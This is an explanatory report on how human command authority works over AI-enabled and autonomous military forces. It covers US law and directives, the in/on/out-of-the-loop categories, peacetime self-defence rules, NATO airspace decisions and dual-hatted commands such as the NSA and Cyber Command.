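# Human command authority over AI-enabled military forces, in peacetime and in fast engagements

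## What is command authority, and what does AI change about it?

Command authority is the lawful power to direct a military force. Whoever holds it may order the force to use its weapons, limit how it uses them, and make it stop. The power passes from the head of government to the fighting unit through a chain of command. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in national security, President Trump defined that chain as "the properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control. By that definition, the chain is made up of people. Software can propose an order or carry one down the chain, but it has no rank and nobody owes it obedience.

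In the United States, an order to attack goes from the president to the secretary of defense, whom the present administration calls the secretary of war. The secretary passes it to a combatant commander, the officer in charge of American operations in one region or of one kind of mission. This commander has operational control of the forces assigned to a mission, which means the authority to organise and employ them. The army, navy and other services remain responsible for training, equipping and administering those forces. The combatant commander passes the order through subordinate headquarters to a squadron, ship or battery, and it becomes more specific along the way. A president may approve a campaign against a country's missile force, while a weapon crew gets a set of coordinates and a time.

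Other states divide the offices differently, but a few people with a weapon still carry out the order. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone takes three to six people. They include a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack.

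Superiors cannot foresee every shot, so they also give standing permissions. Rules of engagement are orders that set when, where and against whom a force may use weapons. A commander can also delegate a decision to a subordinate while staying responsible for it. Under pre-delegation, the commander does this in advance, and the delegation takes effect under stated conditions. Responsibility, the duty to answer for what the force does, stays with people when they use AI, at least on paper. The U.S. Department of Defense adopted that principle in 2020 and restated it in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the main American policy on weapons that can act by themselves.

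### Where AI acts in an attack

American doctrine, in *JP 3-60* (2018), divides an attack on a target that turns up during operations into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess the result. To "fix" a target is to establish what it is and exactly where it is. "Target" is the decision step, in which the staff choose a weapon, check the strike against the law and the rules of engagement, and obtain approval. Soldiers call the whole sequence the kill chain.

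Militaries began automating the firing step of this chain decades ago. In the 1980s the United States deployed Patriot and Aegis, air-defence systems that could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched on that mode (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that detects and destroys enemy radars, was arguably an autonomous weapon too, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article in the online law and policy journal Just Security.

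Newer AI is often used earlier in the sequence, in decision-support systems, which find, rank or recommend targets or actions but do not fire. For the "find" step, Ukraine's Delta system combines data from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors with allied intelligence and reports that civilians send to a chatbot. For "fix" and "track", Bondar and Mande report that automatic target recognition on drones is already routine in Ukraine. For the decision step, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe software that shows an artillery officer the likely threats, ranks them by priority and suggests which unit should shoot. It can then write the target assignment in the right format and send it. Israel's Gospel and Lavender are also decision-support systems, as is the Maven Smart System, the best-known American example.

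Twenty people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The ratio is probably rough, but a staff that small has far fewer people who might notice that a target is wrong.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that American forces in the 2026 war with Iran had used AI to send over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, as reported in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. That averages about one target every three minutes. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports a faster pace on the first day, with 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Neither figure shows how long anyone thought about a given target, since staffs work in parallel and can prepare targets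 long before a war.

David Deptula, a retired general who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. That distinction gets harder to draw once the software that recommends actions also sends the orders. Bondar and Mande therefore want the Pentagon to treat any software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets through the weapons it commands. They expect such software to work without a human operator soon. But Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the Iran campaign, wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when.

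AI also affects the last step, assessment. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, warns that staff learn what a strike did from the same data systems that informed the decision to strike, so they infer the outcome without observing it. An error in the data could then make a failed strike look successful.

### In, on and out of the loop

A person's role is usually described in relation to a "loop", the repeated cycle of observing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves the target. With a human on the loop, it can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it attacks by itself and nobody is in a position to stop it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 uses other terms, which match these only roughly. In June 2026 the White House told the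 Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

| Loop term | What the person does | Nearest category in Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Selects or approves the target, or a specific target group, before any attack | Semi-autonomous weapon system |
| On the loop | Supervises, and can stop an attack that the system has begun | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system |
| Out of the loop | Activates the system and cannot intervene afterwards | Autonomous weapon system without operator supervision |

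The U.S. Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. This includes operator-supervised weapons, even though a person is watching them. They differ from other autonomous weapons because they are designed to let operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", though operators may not always be able to do so in practice.

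Semi-autonomous weapons may also search for, identify, track and rank targets, time the shot and home in on their own, provided an operator has selected the individual target or specific target group. A homing missile that needs no guidance after launch falls in this category. The Pentagon's examples of a specific target group are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. A model of tank does not qualify, because if an operator could select every tank of that model, the weapon would be choosing which ones to attack and the category would be meaningless.

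Even the narrower rule leaves hard cases. The article in Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation which reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists, so it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt the tanks one by one. The directive's definitions do not specify how closely a group must stay together, or for how long after the approval.

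The same weapon can also move between categories. The Altius 600 and 700, made by the American company Anduril, are drones linked through its Lattice software. They can recognise and track targets, coordinate with one another and carry out a whole mission by themselves. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the drone has identified a potential target, the operator must decide whether to engage or abort. That puts the human in the loop. If a commander waives this approval but keeps someone watching the screen, the Altius becomes an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. If nobody is watching, or if jamming cuts the link and the drone can still attack, the human is out of the loop.

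In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) quotes Brian Cox's similar description of a system that can run with a human in, on or out of the loop "depending on the preference of the operator". The Pentagon's approval rules account for such systems by classing a weapon as autonomous if its makers intend it to act autonomously in any of its modes.

An outsider can therefore rarely tell from the hardware which kind of weapon a force has used. A 2021 United Nations report described how the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, was used in Libya without a data link to an operator, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which its manufacturer disputes. Accounts of Russia's V2U drone also conflict. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and Just Security relays reports that it can find, choose and attack a target with no operator. Bondar and Mande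 also call it fully autonomous, yet they hold that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone. Resolving such disputes would require the settings, orders and logs, which armies seldom publish.

### The right, the ability and the knowledge to decide

Governments describe the human's role in different words. American policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, requires weapons designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Britain's standard is "appropriate human oversight" and, in a related policy, "meaningful human control". According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, NATO's principles ask for appropriate judgment and care and for clear human responsibility. None of these phrases by itself requires a person to approve each target. Directive 3000.09 provides for weapons that attack with no further human input, so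 its text does not support Annett and Giordano's reading that it mandates human involvement in every engagement.

"Control" can mean having the right to decide, being able to decide in time, or knowing enough to decide well. Suppose an officer supervises a ship's missile defences in automatic mode. Her orders allow her to cancel any engagement, so she has the right to decide. The veto window is the time between the system's decision to attack and the last moment a person can stop the attack. If it lasts two seconds and she needs five to read the display, she can't decide in time. If she has a full minute but the display shows only a red symbol marked "hostile", with no grounds for the label, she can decide in time but doesn't know enough to decide well. People in that position often accept the machine's output without enough independent checking, a tendency called automation bias.

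A superior can grant the right to command with a signature, but the ability and knowledge to use it depend on engineering, staffing and practice, which an order can't produce immediately. Official documents do not always distinguish the three. The White House memorandum, for example, defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This definition covers the ability to act and some of the knowledge, but not who is entitled to take the corrective action.

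Annett and Giordano argue that growing autonomy leaves operators' formal right to decide intact but strains the ability and knowledge they need to exercise it. Operators have less time to deliberate, and the software ranks and frames the options before anyone sees them. This shifts more of the real influence to the people who design, program and authorise the system. Annett and Giordano call the effects on human thinking measurable but report no measurements, so their argument needs evidence from elsewhere.

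AI may also leave commanders better informed. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left information "on the floor" because it had too few analysts. Software could read that material. Much depends on how the force uses the time it saves. If software cuts an hour's work to a minute, a commander can spend the remaining 59 minutes examining the target, or can attack more targets.

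### Why peacetime matters

A crew with ten seconds to act has to rely on the display, software and training that other people provided, or failed to provide, months or years earlier. A commander who takes over the force on the first day of a war inherits the same limits. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon's designers to make clear to trained operators which actions the system performs and which the operator performs, and to provide procedures for switching functions on and off. It also requires combatant commanders to use the weapon in keeping with its design, testing, operator training and approval.

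Purchasing decisions can limit a commander's choices before a fight begins. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record, which gives it stable funding, and by then every combatant command was using it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Commanders at all those headquarters now share a tool that has its own way of presenting a battle. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the US Army has ordered faster fielding of autonomous fires, meaning artillery and missile units, by fiscal year 2028. Once a force has bought weapons to fight at machine speed and organised its units around them, a commander who wants to fight more slowly and deliberately may not have the people to do it.

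Next, someone chooses how sure the software must be before it labels a contact hostile, and that choice affects every later decision to fire. The services must certify that operators have trained under the rules of engagement that apply or can reasonably be expected to apply. Before a war, trainers therefore have to guess what its rules will be, and crews will bring the habits they form in that training into their first engagement. Standing orders then determine which mode the weapon is in when the first alarm sounds, and whether the crew may change it without asking.

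Militaries can even choose targets before a war begins. Israel "banks" them in AI-enabled databases that track and update thousands of targets, according to RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), a study from a British defence institute. This gives analysts more time than they would have during the fighting. But a commander in the first hour of a war may then be approving a strike based on a judgment someone else made months earlier, and will need to know whether the building still holds what it held then.

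## Who may order force in peacetime, and where do AI-enabled units fit?

In peacetime, an American warship or air-defence battery has a place in a chain of command and standing permission to defend itself, but no order to attack anyone. An AI-enabled unit gets its place in the chain and its permission in the same way as any other unit, under rules that Congress and the Pentagon wrote with human crews in mind.

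### The chain set by statute

In 1986, Congress set the chain of command in section 162 of Title 10 (Armed Forces) of the U.S. Code. It runs from the president to the secretary of defense to the combatant commanders, unless the president directs otherwise. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, is not in that chain. The president may send orders through the chairman, and the secretary may ask him to oversee the combatant commands, but under section 163 that oversight carries no command authority.

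The army, navy and air force departments assign units to the combatant commands as the secretary directs. The combatant commander normally commands an assigned unit, and only the secretary can authorise its transfer to another combatant command. An unassigned unit stays with its service.

Section 164 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code gives combatant commanders operational control of their units and lets them set the chain of command below them and direct joint training and logistics. Section 165 leaves administration and support with the services. The Army could therefore recruit all of a drone company's soldiers and buy all its drones, but have no authority to decide whether the company attacks.

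A software update can fall on both sides of this division. Suppose army engineers send out an update that lowers the confidence a system needs before it labels a vehicle hostile. The update is formally equipment support, which is the army's responsibility, but it also changes what the unit will shoot at, which is the combatant commander's. Section 164 lets commanders coordinate and approve the aspects of support that their missions depend on, including control of equipment, so they have a legal basis for asking to see the update before it goes out. Commanders who think they have too little control over a unit must also tell the secretary promptly, but they can't object to an update they don't know about.

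### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, which could move the boundary between supplying forces and using them. According to Army Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), a four-star officer will lead the command, which will have "service-like authorities" and the job of spreading autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces.

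The command does not exist yet. Hegseth gave the preparatory work to Project Agincourt, a one-year effort. Its leaders are Owen West, a former Marine who directed the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they want initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. They plan to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January.

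In April, according to Inside Government Contracts, Hegseth told a House committee that he would soon announce a "sub-unified command", which would have been a headquarters inside an existing combatant command. In the summer he created a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that this office took over the services' unmanned programmes for all ground vehicles, all small aircraft and almost all sea vehicles. By the autumn he wanted something larger than a sub-unified command, a twelfth combatant command.

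Most of the evidence suggests that AutoWarCom would supply forces to other commanders rather than command them in combat. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a command dedicated to "building and providing" these capabilities. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed a similar command in its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft, quoted in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), would make that command responsible for training, doctrine and "operational employment through other combatant commands". Under that wording, AutoWarCom would prepare a drone unit and the commander in Europe or the Pacific would send it to fight.

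The November memo is harder to interpret. West and Strasiser wrote that the command would "rapidly build and sustain" unmanned capabilities, which sounds like a supplier's role. They also wrote that it would lead the department "in autonomous warfare" and "deliver persistent combat power", which could describe either role. Hegseth has said that each service will set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Services normally use component commands to provide forces to a combatant commander, so AutoWarCom will probably have its own units. Under section 162, its commander would command them until the secretary transferred them.

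Special Operations Command is the closest precedent for AutoWarCom. Congress gave it its own budget and the power to buy equipment specific to special operations. Its units normally fight under the regional commander, but the president or the secretary can direct the head of Special Operations Command to run a particular mission. President Trump's 2018 memorandum creating Space Command also gave that command both roles, assigning it the general responsibilities of a combatant command and making it the provider and trainer of space forces for the other combatant commands. AutoWarCom could likewise supply most of its units to other commands and still direct a few attacks itself. Neither the Senate wording nor the reported mission statement clearly rules that out.

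Even a command that only supplied units would have considerable influence over the fighting. A regional commander would receive drone units whose software settings and training another four-star officer had chosen, and might need that officer's engineers to change them. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*, relaying Air & Space Forces Magazine, lists the command's structure and its relation to the services' existing programmes among the open questions. Private suppliers may also place their own limits on the software.

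Project Agincourt complicates matters further through what Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition", in which operators and engineers would develop weapons together in short cycles and test them in exercises and, when possible, in combat. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* describes the aim as moving "decisions and dollars" closer to frontline units. Ukraine has shown the value of adapting quickly. But a unit that tests a new weapon in combat is equipping itself and using force at the same time, and Title 10 assigns those activities to different people. The regional commander can call off the attack, but it is less clear who decides that the weapon has failed its trial and must be grounded.

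### What Congress has to approve

Under section 161 of Title 10, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §161*, the president establishes combatant commands and, except in wartime or when war is imminent, must notify Congress within 60 days. Trump created Space Command under that section in 2018. Vincent's claim that a new unified combatant command requires statutory authorisation therefore seems too strong.

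Hegseth needs the Senate to confirm the commander, and he needs Congress for money and for any service-like powers that existing law does not provide. The start-up money was to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate by a simple majority. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported that the bill's passage was in doubt by late October. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for the command in the annual defence bill as shaky.

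The Senate's draft bill would allow the Pentagon to create a robotics command but would not require it to. The Senate Armed Services Committee describes the bill as "permitting the establishment" of the command, although Liang says the committee wants to "mandate" one. The proposed command would have only limited powers to buy equipment, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026).

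If Congress does nothing, West and Strasiser wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". One way to do this is through Section 165, which lets him move responsibility for administering and supporting forces from a service to another part of the department, including a combatant command. He could give AutoWarCom much of a service's work this way, but not money that Congress has not appropriated.

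### Self-defence without a new order

Whoever ends up owning the drone units, their crews will need to know what they may do when no one has ordered an attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set this out for American forces in their standing rules of engagement, whose public part dates from 2005. Under these rules, unit commanders have the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property they have orders to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of these. Both terms also cover force used or threatened to stop American forces from doing their job.

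A captain at sea doesn't need Washington's approval to respond to an imminent attack. The standing rules let people at any level judge whether an attack is imminent, based on all the facts known at the time, and "imminent" need not mean "within seconds". The response must be necessary and proportionate. If time and circumstances permit, the unit should first warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw. Superiors may add restrictions, and many missions within American territory come under separate and generally tighter rules.

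Senior authorities can also declare an enemy force hostile. Units may then attack that force wherever they positively identify it, without waiting for it to threaten them. This permission is mostly for war, and it suits software much better than the self-defence rule does. Identifying a model of tank depends on its shape, heat and movement, and engineers can collect thousands of labelled examples, whereas judging hostile intent, as the self-defence rule can require, means predicting what somebody will do next.

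Human crews have failed to fire on an attacker and have fired on civilians by mistake. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet approached the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The crew tracked and radioed the jet but did not shoot, and it hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. In July 1988, in the same waters, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on a scheduled route, killing all 290 people aboard. In both cases, an aircraft was approaching an American warship and had not satisfactorily answered the ship's radio calls.

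The second case partly supports using more software. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded that the airliner was climbing, while men in the control room reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. Better presentation of the system's data might have saved the aircraft. But a climbing aircraft can still be hostile, so even when software gives the correct height, speed and course, the captain may still have to judge whether the aircraft is a threat.

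One problem is that real attacks are so rare in peacetime that even accurate software can raise far more false alarms than real ones. In a hypothetical case, a ship's software monitors 10,000 approaches, one of which is an attack. If it catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless approaches, it will raise about 100 false alarms for the one real attack. An officer can respond to each alarm by looking again, calling on the radio or turning the ship, but a weapon that fired at every alarm would shoot at about 100 harmless contacts.

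Because attacks are rare, engineers also have few real ones to train the software on, and an adversary can exploit that gap. It might send harmless flights towards the ship to find out what triggers an alarm, or repeat them until the crew and the software both treat a close approach as normal. The ship's sensors may not detect some of the best evidence of intent, such as a sudden diplomatic crisis that makes the same flight path more alarming, or a local fishing festival that might explain thirty small boats.

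Incoming missiles are much easier for software to assess than small drones, because somebody has already fired and the software only has to recognise the missile and work out where it is going. A drone that films a base and one that carries a grenade can look the same on radar until very late.

### The counter-drone memorandum

The Pentagon is pressing its officials to move faster against those small drones. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum intended to get counter-drone systems to operators sooner. According to ExecutiveGov, the department said the memo does not change existing rules on operational use, so it did not give base commanders any new authority to shoot at drones.

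Hegseth changed the approval process around that decision. Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. If an approving office has not replied within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office. Commanders should weigh both the risk of delay and the risk of using the system.

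Much of this is reasonable, because a second identical safety review probably adds little safety, and a drone that gets through while a request awaits approval can kill people. But the memo puts more pressure on officials who reject requests than on those who approve them. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation. ExecutiveGov reports no matching duty to explain an approval.

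In a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance dated 5 November, Hegseth continued to press officials to act. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record any delay or denial of a request to employ counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction". An official who carefully refuses a request therefore creates a record of a risk, while approving one too easily may leave no such record until something goes wrong.

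The memo also allows interim approvals when testing suggests low or manageable risk, so operators can use a system before its longer-term documentation is complete. For a system that uses AI to tell drones from birds or light aircraft, the unfinished documents could include the fuller test results, which a commander needs in order to know how often the label "hostile drone" is wrong.

As a safeguard in the same memo, Hegseth counts delivery of a system as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, with the right training and permissions. According to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), the task force's spokesman said it wants "lawful, safe, and effective" operations. The memo is too recent to show whether commanders will also fire sooner. They will be making the same legal judgment as before, in a department whose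 head has written that "self-imposed restrictions" will not delay protection against drones.

### Who may fire in NATO's airspace

In NATO, one authority can launch a fighter in peacetime while another decides whether it may shoot. Allies keep armed fighters on alert around the clock for this peacetime mission, called air policing. NATO operations centres, such as those at Uedem in Germany and Torrejón in Spain, launch them when an aircraft has no flight plan, switches off its transponder or stops answering the radio. The pilots identify the aircraft and escort it away if necessary. The centres work under the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, an American general who also commands US forces in Europe.

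Governments have largely kept the decision to shoot for themselves, though pilots under attack may still defend themselves. If hijackers take over an airliner, the decision belongs to the country whose airspace it is in, and the country that sent the jets may forbid its pilots to take part. In 2006, for example, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down.

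In wartime, the allied governments agree rules of engagement for air defence in the North Atlantic Council, where each of them has to consent. The supreme commander can then delegate the authority to fire to air commanders, controllers and missile batteries. A battery crew no longer needs to ask a minister about each aircraft that meets the criteria in the crew's orders, because the politicians have already made the decision for that whole class of targets.

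Russian drones tested the peacetime arrangement on the night of 9 September 2025, when about twenty of them entered Polish airspace. Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s took off, and allied pilots shot down a few of the drones. Many of the drones appear to have been unarmed decoys. Shooting at even a decoy can endanger people on the ground. The newspaper Rzeczpospolita later reported that a missile from a Polish F-16, not a drone, had damaged a house in the village of Wyryki.

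Within days NATO launched Eastern Sentry, an operation that brought more fighters and air defences to its eastern border, but it announced no transfer of firing authority from governments to the supreme commander. On 19 September three Russian MiG-31 fighters spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace, and allied jets intercepted them without firing. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said afterwards that the alliance decides whether to fire in real time, using intelligence about the aircraft's intent, its weapons and the danger it poses, a test still very close to hostile intent.

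The clearer changes came from national governments. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said Poland would shoot down objects that violated its airspace but would think twice in ambiguous cases. On 23 September Lithuania's parliament broadened the country's earlier rules by voting to let the army shoot down any drone that enters its airspace without permission.

Lithuania's rule is far easier to automate than a test of intent. The crew, or its software, has to establish that the object is a drone and that it has crossed the border without clearance. That autumn Poland and Romania began to deploy Merops, an American interceptor drone that can use AI to close on its target when jamming cuts its communications. Under a rule like Lithuania's, the crew of such a system could fire at a drone without deciding what its operator intended. The crew could also lawfully shoot down a harmless drone that had strayed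 off course.

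## What changes when one officer holds two commands?

A dual-hatted commander holds two posts at once. Each post has its own superiors, laws and permitted actions, so the officer may be allowed to order something in one post but not in the other. *Defense Cybersecurity* (2017), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, cites American officials who said the practice is fairly common among senior leaders. For example, the general who defends the American homeland also heads the air-defence command that the United States shares with Canada.

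A human staff can usually tell which of the commander's two posts an order comes from, but software that serves both posts can't make that distinction unless somebody has built the information into it.

### The NSA and Cyber Command

General Joshua Rudd directs the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. He also leads US Cyber Command, the combatant command that defends military networks and attacks adversaries' networks. He answers to both the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026).

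In his written answers before confirmation, published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*, Rudd wrote that Cyber Command is under the defense secretary and an assistant secretary for cyber policy. He wrote that the NSA is under the director of national intelligence and an under secretary who acts for the defense secretary. The defense secretary therefore has authority over both, but the director of national intelligence is not in the chain of command for a military attack.

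In 2010, President Obama put the NSA's director in charge of the new Cyber Command so that it could use the agency's networks and tools. The two organizations often want different things from the same foreign computer. An NSA team may want to read its messages unnoticed for years when a Cyber Command team wants to shut it down immediately, which would probably reveal how the Americans got in. The NSA collects under intelligence law, much of it in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, while Cyber Command fights under Title 10.

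Rudd is now bringing AI into Cyber Command and the NSA together. In spring 2026 he set up one task force to work out how to run commercial AI models safely on their most secret networks. A Cyber Command officer leads it, and the NSA's AI Security Center provides most of the technical expertise, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relays reporting by Politico. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that Cyber Command also received its first dedicated AI funding this year and is building infrastructure that lets operators switch between models. In September Rudd began reorganising the NSA into five centres, one of them for AI. Matishak's *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (2026) found it unclear how this would change the agency's relationship with Cyber Command.

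Congress has made the two posts hard to separate. Under a 2016 law, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs must first certify that a split would not pose unacceptable risks to Cyber Command's effectiveness. Among other things, Cyber Command would need adequate networks, tools and command systems. The 2026 defense act also bars the Pentagon from spending money to reduce the commander's responsibilities. This "effectively preserves" the arrangement, according to The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command*.

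But Congress is still considering alternatives, and it also ordered exercises to compare ways of commanding cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Spending bans of this kind often cover only one year's funding, and by October 2026 the next defence bill had stalled in the Senate. The administration also disputes Congress's power to limit it, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*.

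### Europe, Korea and the National Guard

NATO's supreme commander receives American orders through the Pentagon and political direction from the North Atlantic Council. Allied governments transfer units to the commander for NATO operations, but they can limit what those units do and can take them back. In the 2026 defence act, Congress restricted the Pentagon's ability to give up the NATO post.

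General Wesley Clark held both the NATO and US commands during NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, but the two chains of command did not merge. American planners kept stealth aircraft and cruise missiles in a US-only channel. The Pentagon later concluded that the parallel structures had complicated planning and unity of command.

AI could make a similar division harder to see. NATO bought its own version of the Maven targeting system in 2025, so the supreme commander now has related software in both posts. Suppose an American analyst nominates a target using intelligence that the United States does not share with every ally. If the target then appears on a NATO screen without that intelligence, allied officers can approve it but have little basis for checking it.

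One American general holds three posts in South Korea. He commands US forces in the country, the United Nations Command (which oversees the 1953 armistice), and the Combined Forces Command (the US–Korean wartime headquarters). South Korea's Joint Chiefs have controlled Korean troops in peacetime since 1994. When both governments agree to raise the alert level far enough, designated Korean units pass to the Combined Forces Command, whose commander takes direction from both countries.

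In May 2020, North Korean soldiers fired on a South Korean guard post, and South Korean troops fired back about half an hour later. The United Nations Command, led by an American general, concluded that both sides had broken the armistice, and Seoul objected. The general's headquarters was judging the conduct of troops he did not control in peacetime.

Suppose the two armies share software that matches North Korean guns with batteries that could hit them. In peacetime, the Combined Forces Command could use it to plan and to see which South Korean batteries are within range, but not to order them to fire. When the alert level rises, somebody has to change those permissions for every designated unit, perhaps under bombardment. A battery could take orders from the wrong headquarters if its permissions change too early, or reject a lawful order to fire if they change too late.

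The two governments agreed in 2007 to move wartime control to a Korean commander in 2012. They later postponed the date to 2015, and in 2014 replaced it with three conditions. South Korea must be able to lead the combined defence, the alliance must be able to counter the North's nuclear weapons and missiles, and the regional security situation must be suitable. In November 2025 the defence ministers agreed to seek certification in 2026 of the future headquarters' full operational capability, the second of three stages. President Lee Jae-myung wants to complete the transfer before his term ends in 2030.

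A Korean general would then lead the Combined Forces Command, with an American deputy. Korean units would still move from their own Joint Chiefs to the combined headquarters when the alert level rose, so the software's permissions would still have to change.

Inside the United States, the two superiors can be the president and a state governor. Under section 325 of Title 32, a National Guard officer can command both state and federal troops if the president authorises it and the governor consents. This dual-status commander normally has one deputy for each force and passes orders down two separate chains. Officers have used the arrangement for hurricanes and large public events. But it depends on political agreement, and when President Trump took federal control of California's Guard in June 2025 over the governor's objection, the troops came under a single federal chain.

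Federal troops generally may not enforce civilian law, but Guard members under the governor often may, even when the two forces are working on the same street. If a drone with image-recognition software films a break-in while searching for flood survivors, a Guard member may be allowed to help police find the suspect even if a federal soldier beside him is not. The commander therefore needs to control who receives the video and what each force may ask the software to look for.

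### What the reviews of Cyber Command found

The main argument for having one leader is that one person can settle disputes, such as when the NSA wants to keep listening to a network that Cyber Command wants to disable. Two leaders might have to take such a dispute to the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence. Officials told GAO that the arrangement made decisions faster, helped each staff see how the other worked, and let them share training, buildings and networks.

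The same officials listed serious drawbacks. The job might be too broad for one person. One mission could not always meet both staffs' aims. Cyber Command's heavy use of NSA tools made adversaries more likely to discover those tools. Other commands worried that the NSA would favor Cyber Command when they all needed its help.

GAO published no figure for the time the arrangement saved. Of the 25 Pentagon bodies it asked about the arrangement, 14 gave complete answers. Lawfare's *Separating NSA and CYBERCOM?* cautioned that GAO's report gives only the Pentagon's perspective. Still, the officials who described the drawbacks worked inside the system and had no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

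In 2022 a four-member group under Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, re-examined for the Biden administration whether one officer should lead both the NSA and Cyber Command. The group made no formal recommendation, according to The Record's *Review of NSA, Cyber Command leadership structure ends without official recommendation*, but it found "substantial benefits that present compelling evidence for retaining the existing structure". General Paul Nakasone, who then led both organizations, quoted that passage to senators (Matishak, in *One leader for Cyber Command, NSA has ‘substantial benefits,’ report says*). A spokesperson for the director of national intelligence told reporters that the group had found no significant harm that would justify ending the arrangement, The CyberWire reported.

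The government did not publish the review, so outsiders know about it mainly from officials who ran the arrangement or received the findings. Nakasone could easily see the benefits of holding both jobs, but he was less well placed to judge whether one person was doing both properly. Rudd also defended the arrangement before he took over, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CYBERCOM Nominee Cautions Against Creating Cyber Force, Splitting Off NSA*.

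The strain on one person holding both commands has probably grown since 2022. Rudd is reorganising an agency of more than 30,000 people on a 30-day timetable while his joint task force brings in AI. Officials told Matishak that Rudd knows the pace will "break things".

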